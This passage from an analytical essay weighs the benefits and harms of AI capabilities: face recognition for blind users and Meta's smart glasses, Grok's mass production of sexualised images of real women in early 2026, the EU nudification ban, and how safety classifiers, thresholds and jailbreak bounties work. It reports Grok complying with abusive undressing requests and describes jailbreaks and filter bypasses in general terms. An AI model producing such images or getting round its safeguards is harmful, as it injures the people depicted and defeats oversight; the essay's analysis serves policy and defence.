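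User counts are the easiest figures to get, but they usually measure use of the product rather than the capability. The 16,000 testers each asked for about 1.6 descriptions per day, so many of them must have found the app useful. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the photographs contained a face, or how many questions were about one. The 500,000 figure is an even worse measure because it counts people who might use the feature.

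Value to each person is harder to measure. OpenAI mentions "many impassioned comments", but people with strong feelings are the most likely to write in, so a developer can't infer from the comments what the typical tester thought. The comments do show what kinds of use people care about. Somebody who wants to know whether their face is clean before a job interview, or what is in a photograph of a dead parent, has more at stake than someone who would like a tag suggestion. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users to rank the features they would least like to lose.

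Errors also reduce the benefit. One tester complained that the app had "very confidently" reported a dish that was not on the menu, and Be My Eyes told users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions or crossing the street. A wrong name could be worse than no name, because a blind user can't check it by looking. Fortune cites research in which even the best face recognition systems misidentified women and people with darker skin more often than others, so a blind user with mostly Black friends might benefit less from the feature.

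Users can turn to human helpers instead. Be My Eyes lets them switch from the AI session to a human volunteer, and Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are "Changing the Game" for Disabled People* (2026) describes Aira, a service whose professionally trained interpreters can see through the wearer's glasses. These helpers can describe a face well, though the user has to show a private photograph to a stranger. They are a poor substitute when the user wants to know who someone is, because they don't know the user's friends. Developers could measure some of this by counting how often users call a volunteer just after the AI refuses, and how often they give up.

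An average over all users would hide how much of the loss falls on a small group. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, of whom 500,000 are blind, and removing a feature costs each sighted user $1 a year and each blind user $200. The average loss is only about $2, but blind users, who make up 0.5% of all users, bear about half of the $199.5 million total. An exception for them would recover about half the benefit, but a developer who looked only at the average would see no reason to consider one.

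### What chatbots will say about a face

Anthropic lets Claude describe people in photographs but not name them, the same limit OpenAI planned in September 2023. OpenAI's general release at that time was stricter. Understanding AI reported that GPT-4 declined to name even famous people and would not say whether two pictures showed the same person.

If an assistant also refuses to compare faces in two pictures, a blind woman can't upload a labelled picture of her brother and ask whether he is the man in a second one. This comparison needs no database and can only confirm someone the user already has in mind. A stalker could use it to check whether an anonymous dating profile belongs to a former partner, but it wouldn't help him name a stranger.

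Google has set different rules for different products. In 2023 its chatbot, Bard, refused to comment on any picture of a person and deleted the upload, while Google Lens, its visual search tool, correctly identified OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from a photograph. Google Photos recognises faces within a user's own photo library. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces for privacy, but The Decoder found that it then suggested looking for the person through Google Images, social media or a reverse image search. The blurring delayed a user with bad intentions by only a few seconds, but it denied a blind user a description of the person, which a page of search results wouldn't provide.

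### NameTag and Meta's glasses

A chatbot can check a face only when someone uploads a picture, whereas glasses with a camera can check every face that comes into view. Meta tried to build face recognition into its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but gave up because of technical problems and ethical concerns. The glasses sold well without it. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported sales of more than seven million units in 2025 (MacRumors, 2026).

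In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was working on Name Tag, a feature that would tell wearers of its smart glasses whom they were looking at. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026), an internal document proposed releasing it at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. A memo recommended launching in "a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. Meta had not decided whom the glasses should recognise. The options included people the wearer already knew on a Meta platform and anyone with a public account on a site such as Instagram, including many strangers.

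In March, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and many other groups, including the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, urged Meta to drop the "dangerous and reckless product".

On 4 June WIRED reported that Meta had already put much of the system into the glasses' companion app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times, though users couldn't switch the feature on. One model detected faces, another cropped them and a third turned them into faceprints. The app would then compare each faceprint with a store on the phone that Meta's servers could update, and alert the wearer to a match. It would index the cropped images of faces it didn't recognise and save them in a folder marked "pending". Two outside researchers reproduced the main findings, and one of them got the system to recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault.

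Meta removed the code the next day. In *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) counted this as a victory for their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and its allies. The timing supports them, but Meta didn't answer when WIRED asked why it had deleted the code and whether it had planned to do so anyway. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) quotes Meta's vice-president for communications, Andy Stone: "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything."

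In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a narrow version of the feature on a podcast. It would name only people who had introduced themselves to the wearer in person while the glasses were on, or whom the wearer had asked it to remember. Bosworth talked about running into someone at a party and forgetting their name, which Meta calls "the cocktail party problem", as Social Media Today reported. A spokesperson told WIRED that blind and low-vision people had asked for such a feature. The spokesperson also said that it was "not available to consumers today" and that Meta was not building a link to a central database of people.

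The evidence on how narrow the feature would have been is mixed. A May version of the app invited users to "remember the people you met", which fits Bosworth's account. But Meta held a licence for Rank One's software that covered up to ten million templates, far more people than anyone meets. The licence was for a test version, and its limit doesn't prove that Meta intended to load that many. Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had already created the database of faces, or whether people could opt out.

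In August, after the code was gone, Cox (2026) reported in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* that Meta had patented a system that would recognise guests at a dinner party and edit a highlight reel of the evening. In September, parents in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action accusing Meta of illegally collecting children's Facebook and Instagram photos for the unreleased feature. Meta called the suit "without merit", according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

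### Blind wearers and the people they pass

Face identification can help blind people know who is around them. A sighted person who walks into a meeting can see which colleagues are there and choose whom to sit beside, but a blind person has to wait until somebody speaks. OpenAI acknowledged this disadvantage when it wrote of letting blind people identify others "just like sighted people do". Describing a face isn't enough, since "a woman with short dark hair" might be any of three colleagues.

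Sighted people recognise friends, acquaintances and celebrities, but they can't tell a stranger's name from her face. The equal-access argument therefore supports a system that names people the wearer has met, but not one that names everybody with a public Instagram account.

Envision, which makes products for people with low vision, has already helped launch a narrower system, glasses that name only people the wearer has photographed and labelled in its app, according to TechYes (2026). A reader who commented on Understanding AI's article proposed a general rule based on the same idea. The reader argued that recognition is safer when the user supplies the set of faces and very dangerous when the app does, so the law could allow user-supplied sets, perhaps with a cap on the number of people, and ban most app-supplied ones. The rule is attractive because nobody has to guess a user's purpose.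 It would remove only the naming of strangers, so users could still have acquaintances named for them.

Limiting the glasses to faces the user has labelled would still allow some abuse. Abusers often know their victims, so a violent husband could label a photograph of the wife who left him and use the glasses to spot her in a crowd. Someone could also load the app with pictures from the web, though a cap on the number of faces would limit that, and labelling them one at a time would be slow for more than a few targets. The woman in the bar, whose name the man doesn't know, would be much safer under this rule than under Meta's wider option.

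The main reply to the accessibility case is that face recognition harms other people. Aboulafia (2026), who heads a disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accepts in *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* that some blind people find the glasses useful and that some already use other tools to recognise faces. But she objects that Meta used accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for something that threatens everyone's privacy. Disabled people are among those at risk, because they are disproportionately likely to suffer stalking and violence from a partner, and because blind passers-by can't see the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. The light doesn't reliably protect sighted people either. Hawkins (2026) notes in *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* that hobbyists have found ways around it.

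Meta's motive matters less to the decision than Aboulafia suggests. A blind wearer would benefit just as much from the feature if Meta had promoted it cynically. Her point about bystanders is more relevant, and it applies even to a system that identifies only acquaintances. The software has to compute a template of a passing face before it can tell whether the wearer knows that person. If it discards the template at once, a stranger loses very little. NameTag was designed to keep unrecognised faces, which might have helped a wearer label a new acquaintance later but would also have left a record of strangers on the phone.

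US courts have been working out a similar distinction. In 2021 a judge let a case over Apple's Photos app go ahead, reasoning that a company can possess data on somebody else's phone. But in 2022 an Illinois appeals court found that Apple did not "possess" face data stored only on users' own devices, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit over Samsung's photo app because Samsung never received the data. WIRED interprets these cases to mean that control matters more than location: whether the feature is optional, whether users can turn it off, and whether the company can ever reach the data. Bystanders who appear in a user's photos can't turn the feature off.

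The number of wearers matters as much as the design. Nearly all the special benefit goes to blind people, while bystanders become more exposed with every pair of glasses that can identify faces. Be My Eyes had 500,000 users in 2023, and EssilorLuxottica sold 7 million smart glasses in 2025. Offering identification to every wearer would greatly increase that exposure just to solve the cocktail party problem. An accessibility exception could keep much of the benefit with far less exposure, either through an app built for the purpose, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI, or by checking who qualifies.

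If an exception allowed face recognition only on specialist devices, blind people would have to pay more for it. Kelley, writing for the American Foundation for the Blind, observes that Meta's glasses help blind people "purely by chance", because Meta designed them for social media users. For the same reason, they are cheaper than glasses made specially for people with visual impairments.

Blind users would lose far more if the restriction covered the glasses and not just face recognition. CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community* describes wearers using the glasses to have mail, menus and street signs read aloud, none of which involves a face. Kimery (2026) reports in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* that by October 2026 regulators in several countries had begun to impose bans and privacy controls on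 smart glasses. Norway's government was considering how to regulate wearable cameras, and Hawkins reports that the options ranged from limits on recording in public to a complete ban. A complete ban to prevent face recognition, which Meta had not released, would also stop a blind person in Oslo from using the glasses to read a bus timetable.

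## Where the harm falls: fake sexual images of real people

The harm H is also a single sum, so it doesn't show which uses cause the harm or who suffers it, and both matter when choosing between removal and filtering. Fake sexual images of real people are a useful case because people have made them both with apps built only for this and with general image editors that have many harmless uses.

### Uses, users and victims

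A capability's harm can be concentrated in a small share of its uses, users or victims. If it is concentrated in a few uses, a filter can stop the harm and keep most of the benefit, but only if the developer can recognise those uses. Suppose 3 in every 100 requests to an image editor ask it to undress somebody. Nearly all the benefit comes from the other 97, so a developer that can recognise the 3 should block them and allow the rest. If 90 in 100 requests are harmful, a filter preserves so little benefit that the developer will usually do better to remove the whole capability, which also stops the harmful requests a filter would miss.

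A few people may also make many of the harmful requests. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied two million public conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok produced an image in about 50,000 of them. In 1,526, the researchers confirmed that a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. Those 1,526 requests came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone who requested images, and nine accounts made a fifth of these requests.

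Most of the 839 users appeared only once, which limits how much X could have achieved by banning abusers. If X had banned each of them after the first case, and nobody had come back under a new name, 839 cases would still have happened, because a ban comes too late for a user's first victim. The bans would have prevented the other 687, or 45%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and a user they caught once may have made many more requests.

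The victims are mostly women and girls. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims, and Fontana and colleagues judged 81% of the people targeted through Grok to be feminine-presenting. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an investigation that found tens of thousands of fake intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

When the victims are few and well known, a developer can use a simple, narrow filter that blocks requests naming or showing them. That filter would not protect somebody's classmate. Bouchaud (2026) found recognisable public figures in only 6% of 20,000 images that Grok made in late December 2025, according to *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. In the sexualised pictures that Fontana and colleagues studied, about 24% of targets were celebrities and 23% were private individuals,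 although the AI model that sorted people into these groups was right only 52% of the time.

The case for removal can also be stronger when the harm is concentrated on some people, because they may not be the ones who enjoy the capability. Among users who asked Grok for images and whose profile picture showed a face, 83% were classified as male by the software Bouchaud used. The objection about consent applies most plainly when we weigh these users' enjoyment against the distress of the women in the pictures.

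### An undressing app and an image editor

Removing an app that only undresses people in photographs would sacrifice very little benefit. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, describes an audit of 20 websites that sell this service, with features ranging from undressing to showing the person in sexual positions. Some customers may upload pictures of themselves, or of a partner who agreed, so the benefit isn't quite zero. But if the harm is 100 times the benefit, filtering the app is better than removing it only if the filter misses less than 1% of the harm, even if it blocks no legitimate customers. The filter would have to distinguish people who had agreed from people who hadn't, and a photograph doesn't contain that information.

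Removing a tool like this is also simple. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or scantily dressed, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, and users presumably lost no other useful features.

Undressing people is one of thousands of edits that a general image editor can make. People also use the software to change a background or see how a coat would look on them, and they would lose those uses if the developer withdrew image editing altogether. The developer can instead remove a narrower class of edits, such as all edits to photographs of real people, or all edits that leave a real person in less clothing. The second rule would inconvenience swimwear shops and people who want to see how they would look in swimwear, but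 the developer would only have to recognise the type of edit, without guessing whether the person in the picture had consented.

The share of uses that are harmful depends on which uses the total includes. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases of this abuse, which were 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image but only 0.07% of all the public Grok conversations they collected. The lower figure doesn't help decide whether to withdraw image editing, because users would keep the rest of the chatbot either way. The relevant share is the one within the smallest class of uses that the developer could remove separately.

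### Grok in January 2026

xAI introduced image editing for Grok in December 2025. A user on X could reply to anyone's photograph, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Before this, as Fontana and colleagues explain, an abuser had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X a single public reply did all four. Bouchaud found that about 95% of posts tagging Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post.

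Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times its total for the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They ran one AI model over 525,000 of the images to find those showing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images posted in those nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

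The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and estimated a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Bouchaud had already looked at the week up to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of images. Women made up 81% of these people. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

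These estimates are reasonably consistent, given that one counts only women, but none of them measures abuse directly. The CCDH counted swimwear as sexual, so Musk's picture of himself would presumably have qualified. An image also doesn't show whether the person in it consented. The estimate for children is the least precise because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and possible mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty.

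Even if much of the total was harmless, the scale was new. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Those videos were probably far more explicit than a typical Grok bikini picture, so the two numbers don't measure equal harm. But they suggest that much of the harm on X would not have happened without Grok, since undressing apps already existed and had never produced images on this scale.

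### What X restricted

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images dropped sharply. The paywall removed the capability for everyone else, including people who had only made harmless pictures, and kept it for any abuser willing to pay. In an audit summarised by Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz objected that X was now making money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

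On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X went further and said nobody could now prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". As written, this rule removed a small capability, because it applied whatever the user's purpose. It would also stop a woman from editing a holiday picture of herself in a bikini. But the rule covered only Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

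According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The new rule can't explain much of this drop, because X's users were already seeing it around the day the rule began. The paywall or some unannounced change must explain most of it. After the rule, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

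Regulators had also moved quickly, with Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States beginning investigations during the surge. In January the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal content. That law covers Grok because Grok is part of a platform, but it does not cover a standalone undressing app (Tech Policy Press, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). By early February the UK's data protection regulator was investigating as well (OECD, *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation*, 2026).

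### Whether the restrictions worked

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with prompts written to resemble real abuse (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had told it that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so Grok's failures can't be due to the limits of the technology.

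Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by The Verge in which a reporter uploaded photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes on request in the app, on the website and through its chatbot interface on X, and the website didn't require an account. The reporter had consented, but Grok had no way to verify that.

Tests like these show how Grok responds to attempted misuse, but not how often people attempt it. The study by Fontana and colleagues is better evidence of that. Weeks after the restrictions, sexualised images of real people still appeared throughout the study period, usually in a low single-digit percentage of image conversations and once in slightly more than 6%. The overall figure of 3% isn't directly comparable with the 41% to 65% from January. It covers only cases where a user explicitly asked for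 an intimate picture and a human reviewer confirmed the result, whereas the CCDH counted every image of a person in a bikini.

Bouchaud estimates that in late December at least a quarter of posts tagging Grok were requests for an image. In the later sample, from February and March, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image Grok had made. The true fall was probably smaller than tenfold, because the first figure covers requests and the second covers only images that Grok produced. X seems to have reduced abuse partly by reducing image-making of every kind, and nobody has published an estimate of what ordinary users lost.

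The 3% may also be too low. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, and X may have deleted some of those pictures for breaking its rules. They also could not see anything that users made privately. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (June 2026) reported on a review of hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent.

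Many of the requests on X were also hard to recognise individually. Three-quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of change, such as a shorter hem and a different pose. One user asked only for a dress to become "transparent red". A rule against bikinis covers the requests that made headlines in January, but users can still sexualise a picture in many other ways.

Dealing with the images after publication was a poor alternative. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Three weeks later, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. This met Anderljung and Hazell's condition that later measures work badly, at least on X. The case for limiting the editor was therefore stronger than it would have been on a site that acted on victims' reports.

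### The EU ban on "nudification"

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned some AI systems that make such images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two practices to the list of those prohibited by the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

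A company that puts an AI system on the market breaks the ban if the system's "intended purpose" is to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban does not forbid the capability itself, and the regulation's preamble explicitly allows providers to keep developing the technical ability to generate and manipulate images.

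Even an app made solely to produce nude pictures could be lawful if it reliably collected proof that the person depicted had consented. Under the preamble, systems intended to make intimate material should do this. The preamble also allows for medical uses, such as mammograms, and for virtual fitting rooms. Legality depends on consent, which an ordinary image editor can't check, so its maker will probably find it easier to block all realistic nudity of real people. The law may therefore lead many companies to remove the capability even though it doesn't ban it.

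To count as adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The Reuters comparison could matter here, because a company whose product complies with a request that three competitors refuse will struggle to argue that its safeguards match the state of the art.

The ban does not cover everything that angered the public. It leaves out realistic partial nudity if intimate parts are hidden and nothing sexually explicit is happening, so it does not apply to the ordinary bikini pictures that spread widely on X in January. X's own rule was broader in this respect. The ban also does little about individual abusers, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law has to deal with a man who makes a fake nude image from a colleague's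 photograph at home.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil society group, warned during negotiations that the text could punish open-source developers for other people's jailbreaks. The final version partly addresses this concern because corrective measures are assessed in light of how the developer released the system. But a jailbreak changes only the prompt, so it seems unlikely to count as a significant technical modification. It is less clear whether deleting a few lines of filter code, as early users of Stable Diffusion did, would count. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

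It is too early for evidence about the ban's effect. A study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new US law on such images did not reduce activity on three forums where people made them, which gives some reason to doubt that the ban will work. The UK has created new criminal offences for people who make or supply the tools themselves. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

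### Main purpose as a legal test

Under older legal tests, courts consider what a tool is for, or what else people can do with it. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers copied television programmes. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four and held that a product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use, and some copyright owners, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, didn't object to it.

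Under the Sony test, liability depends almost entirely on B. If the lawful uses are substantial, the harm could be many times larger without making the seller liable, even if the seller could easily have prevented it. The Court narrowed this protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) by making companies liable if they promote infringement. It added that a failure to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent, whereas under the EU ban the same kind of failure can be the offence.

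Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects people's voices and likenesses, is stricter on toolmakers than the Sony test. It allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. An app with 30% lawful use might well pass the Sony test but fail this one. Without the word "function", a seller could escape liability by advertising an undressing app as harmless entertainment.

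A main-purpose test works well for single-use tools, but it can miss greater harm from general-purpose ones. If 3% of the million images a popular editor makes each day are abusive, that is 30,000 abusive images a day, perhaps far more than a small undressing app makes in a month, yet the editor's main purpose is still innocent. The test's result can also depend on the period examined and how main purpose is defined. By the CCDH's count, most of Grok's images in early January were sexualised. By March very few of its public images were, though its advertised purpose had not changed. A test based on safeguards avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how good the safeguards must be.

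### OpenAI's reversal on uploaded faces

When OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it barred users from uploading pictures of realistic faces for editing. This removed a mid-sized class of capabilities, since users could still edit pictures of anything else. OpenAI lifted the restriction in September 2022.

Most of the reasons OpenAI gave were about lost benefit. Users wanted to try out hairstyles and clean up the backgrounds of family photographs, filmmakers wanted to edit pictures of people, and a reconstructive surgeon had used the tool to help patients picture the results of an operation. These examples are decent evidence that B was larger than OpenAI had assumed. OpenAI also said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, but the announcement didn't include error rates, so outsiders had to take m, the share of harm the filters would miss,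 on trust. But because OpenAI had kept sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, a request that slipped past the filter was less likely to produce a convincing nude.

OpenAI's caution kept its users from editing faces for about five months. xAI offered the capability first and restricted it later, but changing X's settings doesn't remove altered photographs of women that have already spread across the internet.

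OpenAI's rules on likeness have since moved further from blanket removal. In March 2025 it let ChatGPT generate pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Its Sora video app, released that September, was stricter and required people to opt in before other users could put them in videos. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit non-consensual intimate content and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule therefore bans realistic fakes made without consent but may allow a parody that nobody could mistake for a photograph.

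These rules depend on consent, but someone who uploads a picture of a friend can claim that the friend agreed. OpenAI's system refused the Reuters prompts, but the reporters had often volunteered that the subject had not agreed or would be humiliated, which a real abuser would leave out.

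## How reliable a narrow filter is

Other companies' image generators blocked the prompts that Grok fulfilled, so filters against the same misuse can differ greatly in quality. The share of harm a filter misses (m) and the share of benefit it blocks (a) depend on how the developer builds it, how strictly it is set, and how hard people try to get past it.

### How a classifier is built

A developer starts with a written list of what to allow and what to bar. The list Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers has four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, are part of a security tester's ordinary work, but Anthropic blocks them until it can better control who gets access. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already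 find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass.

The developer then needs examples of each category to train the classifier. People can label real requests, but this is slow, and real requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had AI write the examples instead. Their list of categories, which they call a constitution, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and barred help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote questions in every category, with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers used software to translate and reword these examples and to generate simulated attacks, then added ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false positives. If a new threat appears,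 the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

The trained classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a *threshold* the developer chooses. Checking the question can stop a bad request before the model writes anything, but an innocent-looking question sometimes leads to a dangerous answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop it partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks with one classifier that scores the answer together with the question, because whether an answer is dangerous can depend on the conversation.

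### Moving the threshold when misuse is rare

Some harmless requests score as high as some harmful ones, so a developer who lowers the threshold to catch more misuse also blocks more legitimate requests. The table shows three settings of a hypothetical filter that receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
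|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 80 | 20 | about 10,000 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 95 | 5 | about 100,000 |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 1 | about 500,000 |

As the filter gets stricter, it blocks more legitimate requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Going from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 90,000 more legitimate ones, or 6,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. Going from middle to strict blocks another 100,000 legitimate requests for each extra harmful one stopped. If a wrongly blocked request costs its user $1, moving to the middle setting is worthwhile when a harmful request does more than $6,000 of expected damage, and moving on to the strict setting is worthwhile only when it does more than $100,000.

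At the middle setting, the filter blocks over 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one, because it wrongly blocks 1% of nearly 10 million legitimate requests and catches 95% of only 100 harmful ones. If 100,000 of the requests were harmful, the same filter would stop 95,000 of them and block 99,000 legitimate ones, or about one for one. When misuse is rare, a single blocked request is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent it, and if a developer banned everyone it blocked, nearly all of them would be innocent.

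Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a filter. The middle setting gives the right result for 99% of requests, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right for 99.999%, because only 1 request in 100,000 is a misuse.

Developers can reduce false positives by checking twice. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more accurate one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a simple step quickly discarded most of the irrelevant material. If the first check flags 5% of 10 million harmless requests and the second clears 99% of those, the system blocks only 5,000. However, a harmful request now has two chances to pass. If each check catches 95% of misuse independently, the pair catches only about 90%, so the developer should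 set a low threshold for flagging in the first check.

Anthropic has chosen thresholds in two ways. Sharma and colleagues capped false positives, for example at an extra 0.5% on one set of ordinary conversations, and then chose the threshold that caught the most attacks within that cap. For Fable 5, the company put more weight on letting fewer harmful requests through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The company made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch and expected it to frustrate users.

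### Why an average says little about a determined attacker

A filter's 95% catch rate is an average over a set of test requests. It predicts fairly well how often the filter will catch careless misusers who write similar requests, but a determined attacker looks for requests that pass. If the missed 5% all pass because of the same weakness in the filter, someone who finds it can get through almost every time and tell others how.

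Sharma and colleagues focused on *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. They also sketched a simple model of a multi-step process, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

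That calculation assumes that getting past the filter at one step doesn't make it more likely that the attacker gets past it at the next. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because the same jailbreak can work at every step. The attacker may also manage with a partial answer, or find the missing step in a textbook. And some harms, such as a fake nude picture of a classmate, take only one step, so they lack the protection that many steps provide.

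Bypassing a filter may make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 and then gave it difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A count of successful bypasses can therefore overstate the harm, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find other bypasses that reduce accuracy less.

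### Anthropic's tests in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it first described in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports covered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave, although nine covered more than six in that much detail.

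The prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests on attacks held back from its training, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed for the model's answers. The refusal figure is based on only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied similar methods to the wider set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

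The thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38% come from different filters. Human attackers spent those hours on a version that refused nearly half of all requests. The 0.38% belongs to the practical version, which faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a universal jailbreak of the first generation, found through a bounty programme. The 2025 paper reports none, so later testing presumably found this one.

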